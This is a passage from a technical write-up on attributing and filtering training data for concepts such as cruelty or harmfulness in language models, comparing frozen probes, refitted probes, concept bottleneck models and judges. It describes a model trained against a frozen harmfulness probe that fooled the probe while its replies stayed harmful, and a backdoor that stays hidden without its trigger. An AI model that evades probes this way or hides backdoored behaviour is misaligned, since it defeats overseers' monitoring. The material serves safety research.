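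Developers should therefore compare rankings from several readings, for example from dictionaries with different seeds or persona vectors built from different halves of the prompts. With influence functions, this adds little computation, because every reading can use the same document gradients. The agreement between ordinary influence scores from different training runs gives a rough standard for how closely the rankings should agree. Documents that rank highly under every reading are better candidates for removal than those that rank highly under only one. However, readings that agree may still all measure a correlate of the concept, since readings built from similar examples can make the same mistake.

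Another option is to target a group of features together. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that features which vary between seeds tend to lie in subspaces that stay the same across seeds. If P projects activations onto such a subspace, the target could be φ = aᵀPa, the squared length of the projection, which does not depend on which features are used to describe the subspace. But a squared length has no sign, so it rises whether the model moves towards cruelty or towards its opposite.

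### Retraining moves the representation

The derivation of Concept Influence keeps v constant while the model changes. Suppose instead that both the activations a and the best direction v depend on ε, the extra weight on a training document. By the product rule,

d(vᵀa)/dε = vᵀ(da/dε) + (dv/dε)ᵀa

A frozen reading includes the first term, the movement of the activations along the old direction, but omits the second, the movement of the direction itself.

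Suppose the concept direction is v = (1, 0) and the activation is a = (2, 0), so the reading is 2. Retraining then rotates the whole activation space by 60°, and later layers adjust to match, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. The activation becomes (1, 1.73), and the reading along the original v falls to 1, as if the concept had lost half its strength. Refitting the direction gives (0.5, 0.87), and the reading is 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 1.73 = 2, as before.

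In this example, a initially points exactly along v, so a very small rotation hardly affects the frozen reading. Real activation vectors mostly point in other directions, so their frozen readings are more sensitive to rotation. If a is (2, 5), a rotation of 5° lowers the frozen reading from 2 to 1.56. For any small rotation, the two terms of the derivative cancel exactly. An influence function with a frozen direction keeps only the first term, so it can give a large score to a document that did not change the model's behaviour.

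Networks that start from different seeds may have unrelated axes. Fine-tuning usually changes representations less, but the changes still matter. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the average hidden representations of Llama and Qwen models drift during fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning usually moved the average further than a method designed to limit this drift. If the average moves by s, the average reading from a frozen concept vector v moves by vᵀs, even if the concept has not changed. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, the refusal vector lost some of its effect, which is more direct evidence that a fixed direction can become outdated.

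The methods covered so far handle the problem differently:

| Method | Reading | Measure of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Frozen | Judge |
| Projection difference and vector filter | Frozen, taken from the original model | Judge |
| Goodfire's behaviour vector | Frozen, taken from the model before preference training | Judge |
| Rosser and Lee's probe | Frozen | Judge |
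| Snake probe of Konz and colleagues | Refitted in every network | Refitted probe |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Fixed attention head, measured by what it does | The head's attention to the right token |
| *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Frozen encoder, refitted regression weights | Judge and probability of "I can't" |

Concept-TRAK also holds its direction constant during the calculation, but the direction is a difference in the model's predicted noise. The axes of that output have a fixed meaning, so retraining cannot rotate them.

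Sun and colleagues' predictions for OLMo 3 showed that a reading taken before training can still be useful. Kowal and colleagues suggest comparing original and fine-tuned models more systematically, to separate the effects of how a model represents concepts from the effects of training.

Refitting the probe avoids the problem of rotation, but it can hide real changes. Suppose cruel texts have a reading of 2 and kind texts a reading of 0, with little variation in either group. If retraining lowers the reading for cruel texts to 0.5, a new probe can still separate the groups with 100% accuracy, even though three quarters of the difference has gone. The probe may also learn the concept from its own training examples after the model has partly lost it, as may have happened with the snakes.

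*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to give less harmful or more honest replies, using probes as the only signal of what to change. The models' behaviour improved considerably, yet probes newly trained on them detected harm or dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models had. Probe accuracy shows whether a model's activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, but reveals little about which kind the model will write.

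As a compromise, a developer could translate the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates before applying the original direction. They would run both models on neutral text and fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. In the 60° example, the map would undo the rotation and the reading would return to 2. If training had specifically weakened cruelty, the translated reading should still show most of that weakening. Sadeghi and Becker used such maps to carry probes between models from different families, and the transferred probes reached 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Two versions of one model should be easier to align, although neutral text may provide little information about directions that matter only for cruel text.

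### Filtering removes only what the reading detects

A filter can lower a dataset's concept reading and still leave the behaviour in place. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful answers, of which 60 are openly cruel and 40 give dangerous advice in a friendly tone. A filter that uses an "evil" vector removes the 60. The remaining data has roughly the same average reading as harmless text, but it still contains the 40 friendly answers. These may be enough to misalign the model, as a random 5% of the bad career advice was. Harmless examples in the mixture would weaken the effect, but the filter's score would not reveal the risk.

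Experiments that used probes as a training signal show an extreme version of this failure. The researchers took a model that complied with harmful requests and trained it to lower a harmfulness probe's score on its own replies, while keeping its ordinary behaviour close to the original. When they froze the probe, the model's activations moved to the side the probe classed as harmless, but a separate judge still found the replies harmful. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially.

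Filtering should be less vulnerable than this, because gradient descent can search over all possible weight changes for one that satisfies the probe, while a filter can only choose among existing documents. Still, the success of the updated probes suggests a way to improve filtering. After removing documents and retraining, a developer could collect the harmful replies the model still gives, build a new reading from them and rank the data again. In the example, the second reading would be more likely to find the friendly but dangerous advice.

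Testing any filter requires a measure that does not depend on the concept reading. Most of the retraining experiments in the table used a judge that was given only the model's replies. The snake study did not, and neither did Bhalla and colleagues' prediction test, which compared predicted and observed changes in the same dictionary's features. Bhalla and colleagues also measured refusals separately, which gives better evidence about behaviour. Even a judge is not fully independent if its rubric also helped select the examples used to compute the vector, as it did for Concept Influence. Ideally, a different judge with a differently worded rubric would grade the final models.

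### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model avoids an external reading by building the concepts into the model. Its first stage, g, predicts a fixed list of concepts from the input. Its second stage, f, is usually linear and computes the answer from those predictions alone. A model for diagnosing chest X-rays might first score fluid, scarring and an enlarged heart, then choose a diagnosis from those scores.

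Several of the earlier problems become smaller if the target is one of these scores. The second stage receives only the concept scores, so they determine the answer, and when f is linear, its weights show how much each score contributes. Training also ties each score to human labels for a named concept, so a retrained model produces the score in the same place, and there is no direction to freeze or refit.

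Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, derived influence functions for both stages. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the work to adding new data. Both can estimate the effect of correcting a single concept label without removing the whole example. If an annotator marked fluid on an X-ray that shows none, the estimate for the corrected first stage is

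ḡ = ĝ − H_g⁻¹[∇L_C(correct label) − ∇L_C(wrong label)]

where ĝ stands for the trained weights of the first stage, L_C is its loss on that concept and H_g is its Hessian. The second stage learned from the old concept scores, so it needs a correction too:

f̄ = f̂ + H_f⁻¹ Σ_i [∇L_Y(x_i; ĝ, f̂) − ∇L_Y(x_i; ḡ, f̂)]

Here L_Y is the loss on the final answer, and the sum covers all training examples. The bracket is the change in each example's gradient when the corrected first stage supplies its concept scores. Both studies use EK-FAC to speed up the calculation.

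Removing an entire concept is harder because it changes the number of weights, which an influence function needs to stay the same. The researchers therefore set the concept's row in the last layer of g to zero instead of removing the row. If the second stage is linear, a concept whose score is always zero contributes nothing, so the result is the same as deleting the concept.

The method requires people to label the concepts in the training data, and Lin and colleagues note that these models are often less accurate than ordinary ones because the concept scores do not capture everything useful in the input. Some newer versions need no concept labels, but something else must then supply the concept scores, which may bring back the errors of an external reading. The first stage can also still rely on something that only correlates with the concept, such as a hospital's marking on X-rays that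 usually show fluid. Both studies deal with classifiers, whereas a chatbot would need a list of concepts rich enough to determine every reply, and nobody could label a pretraining corpus for all of them.

### Judges that score behaviour

The other way to avoid an external reading is to make the behaviour itself the target. Let m(y) be a judge's score for reply y, and let the measurement be the model's average score on prompt q:

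φ(θ) = E[m(y)], with y drawn from p_θ(y|q)

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues built a contrast target from ten sampled answers. Apart from scale, it estimates the gradient of this average. The target doesn't use a direction, so it has none that could rotate or become outdated. It also reflects changes in which replies the model writes, while Concept Influence keeps the replies fixed.

This approach replaces errors in the concept reading with errors in the judge, and different judges can disagree widely about the same answers. It also detects only behavior that the chosen prompts elicit. A model with a hidden backdoor would look harmless unless one of the prompts contained the trigger. Features that changed during fine-tuning might reveal the backdoor without it.

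Judges can also score the training documents, but this is a different task because they have to guess what a document will teach the model. In the earlier filtering experiments, they did this well for openly bad financial advice but poorly for harmless-looking data that weakened safety.

Rare behaviours are a particular problem for a target based on sampled replies. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. If all ten are harmless and receive the same score, the contrast target gives every answer zero weight, so every document's influence is also zero. A concept target can still rank documents using one harmful reply, even if the model would rarely write it.
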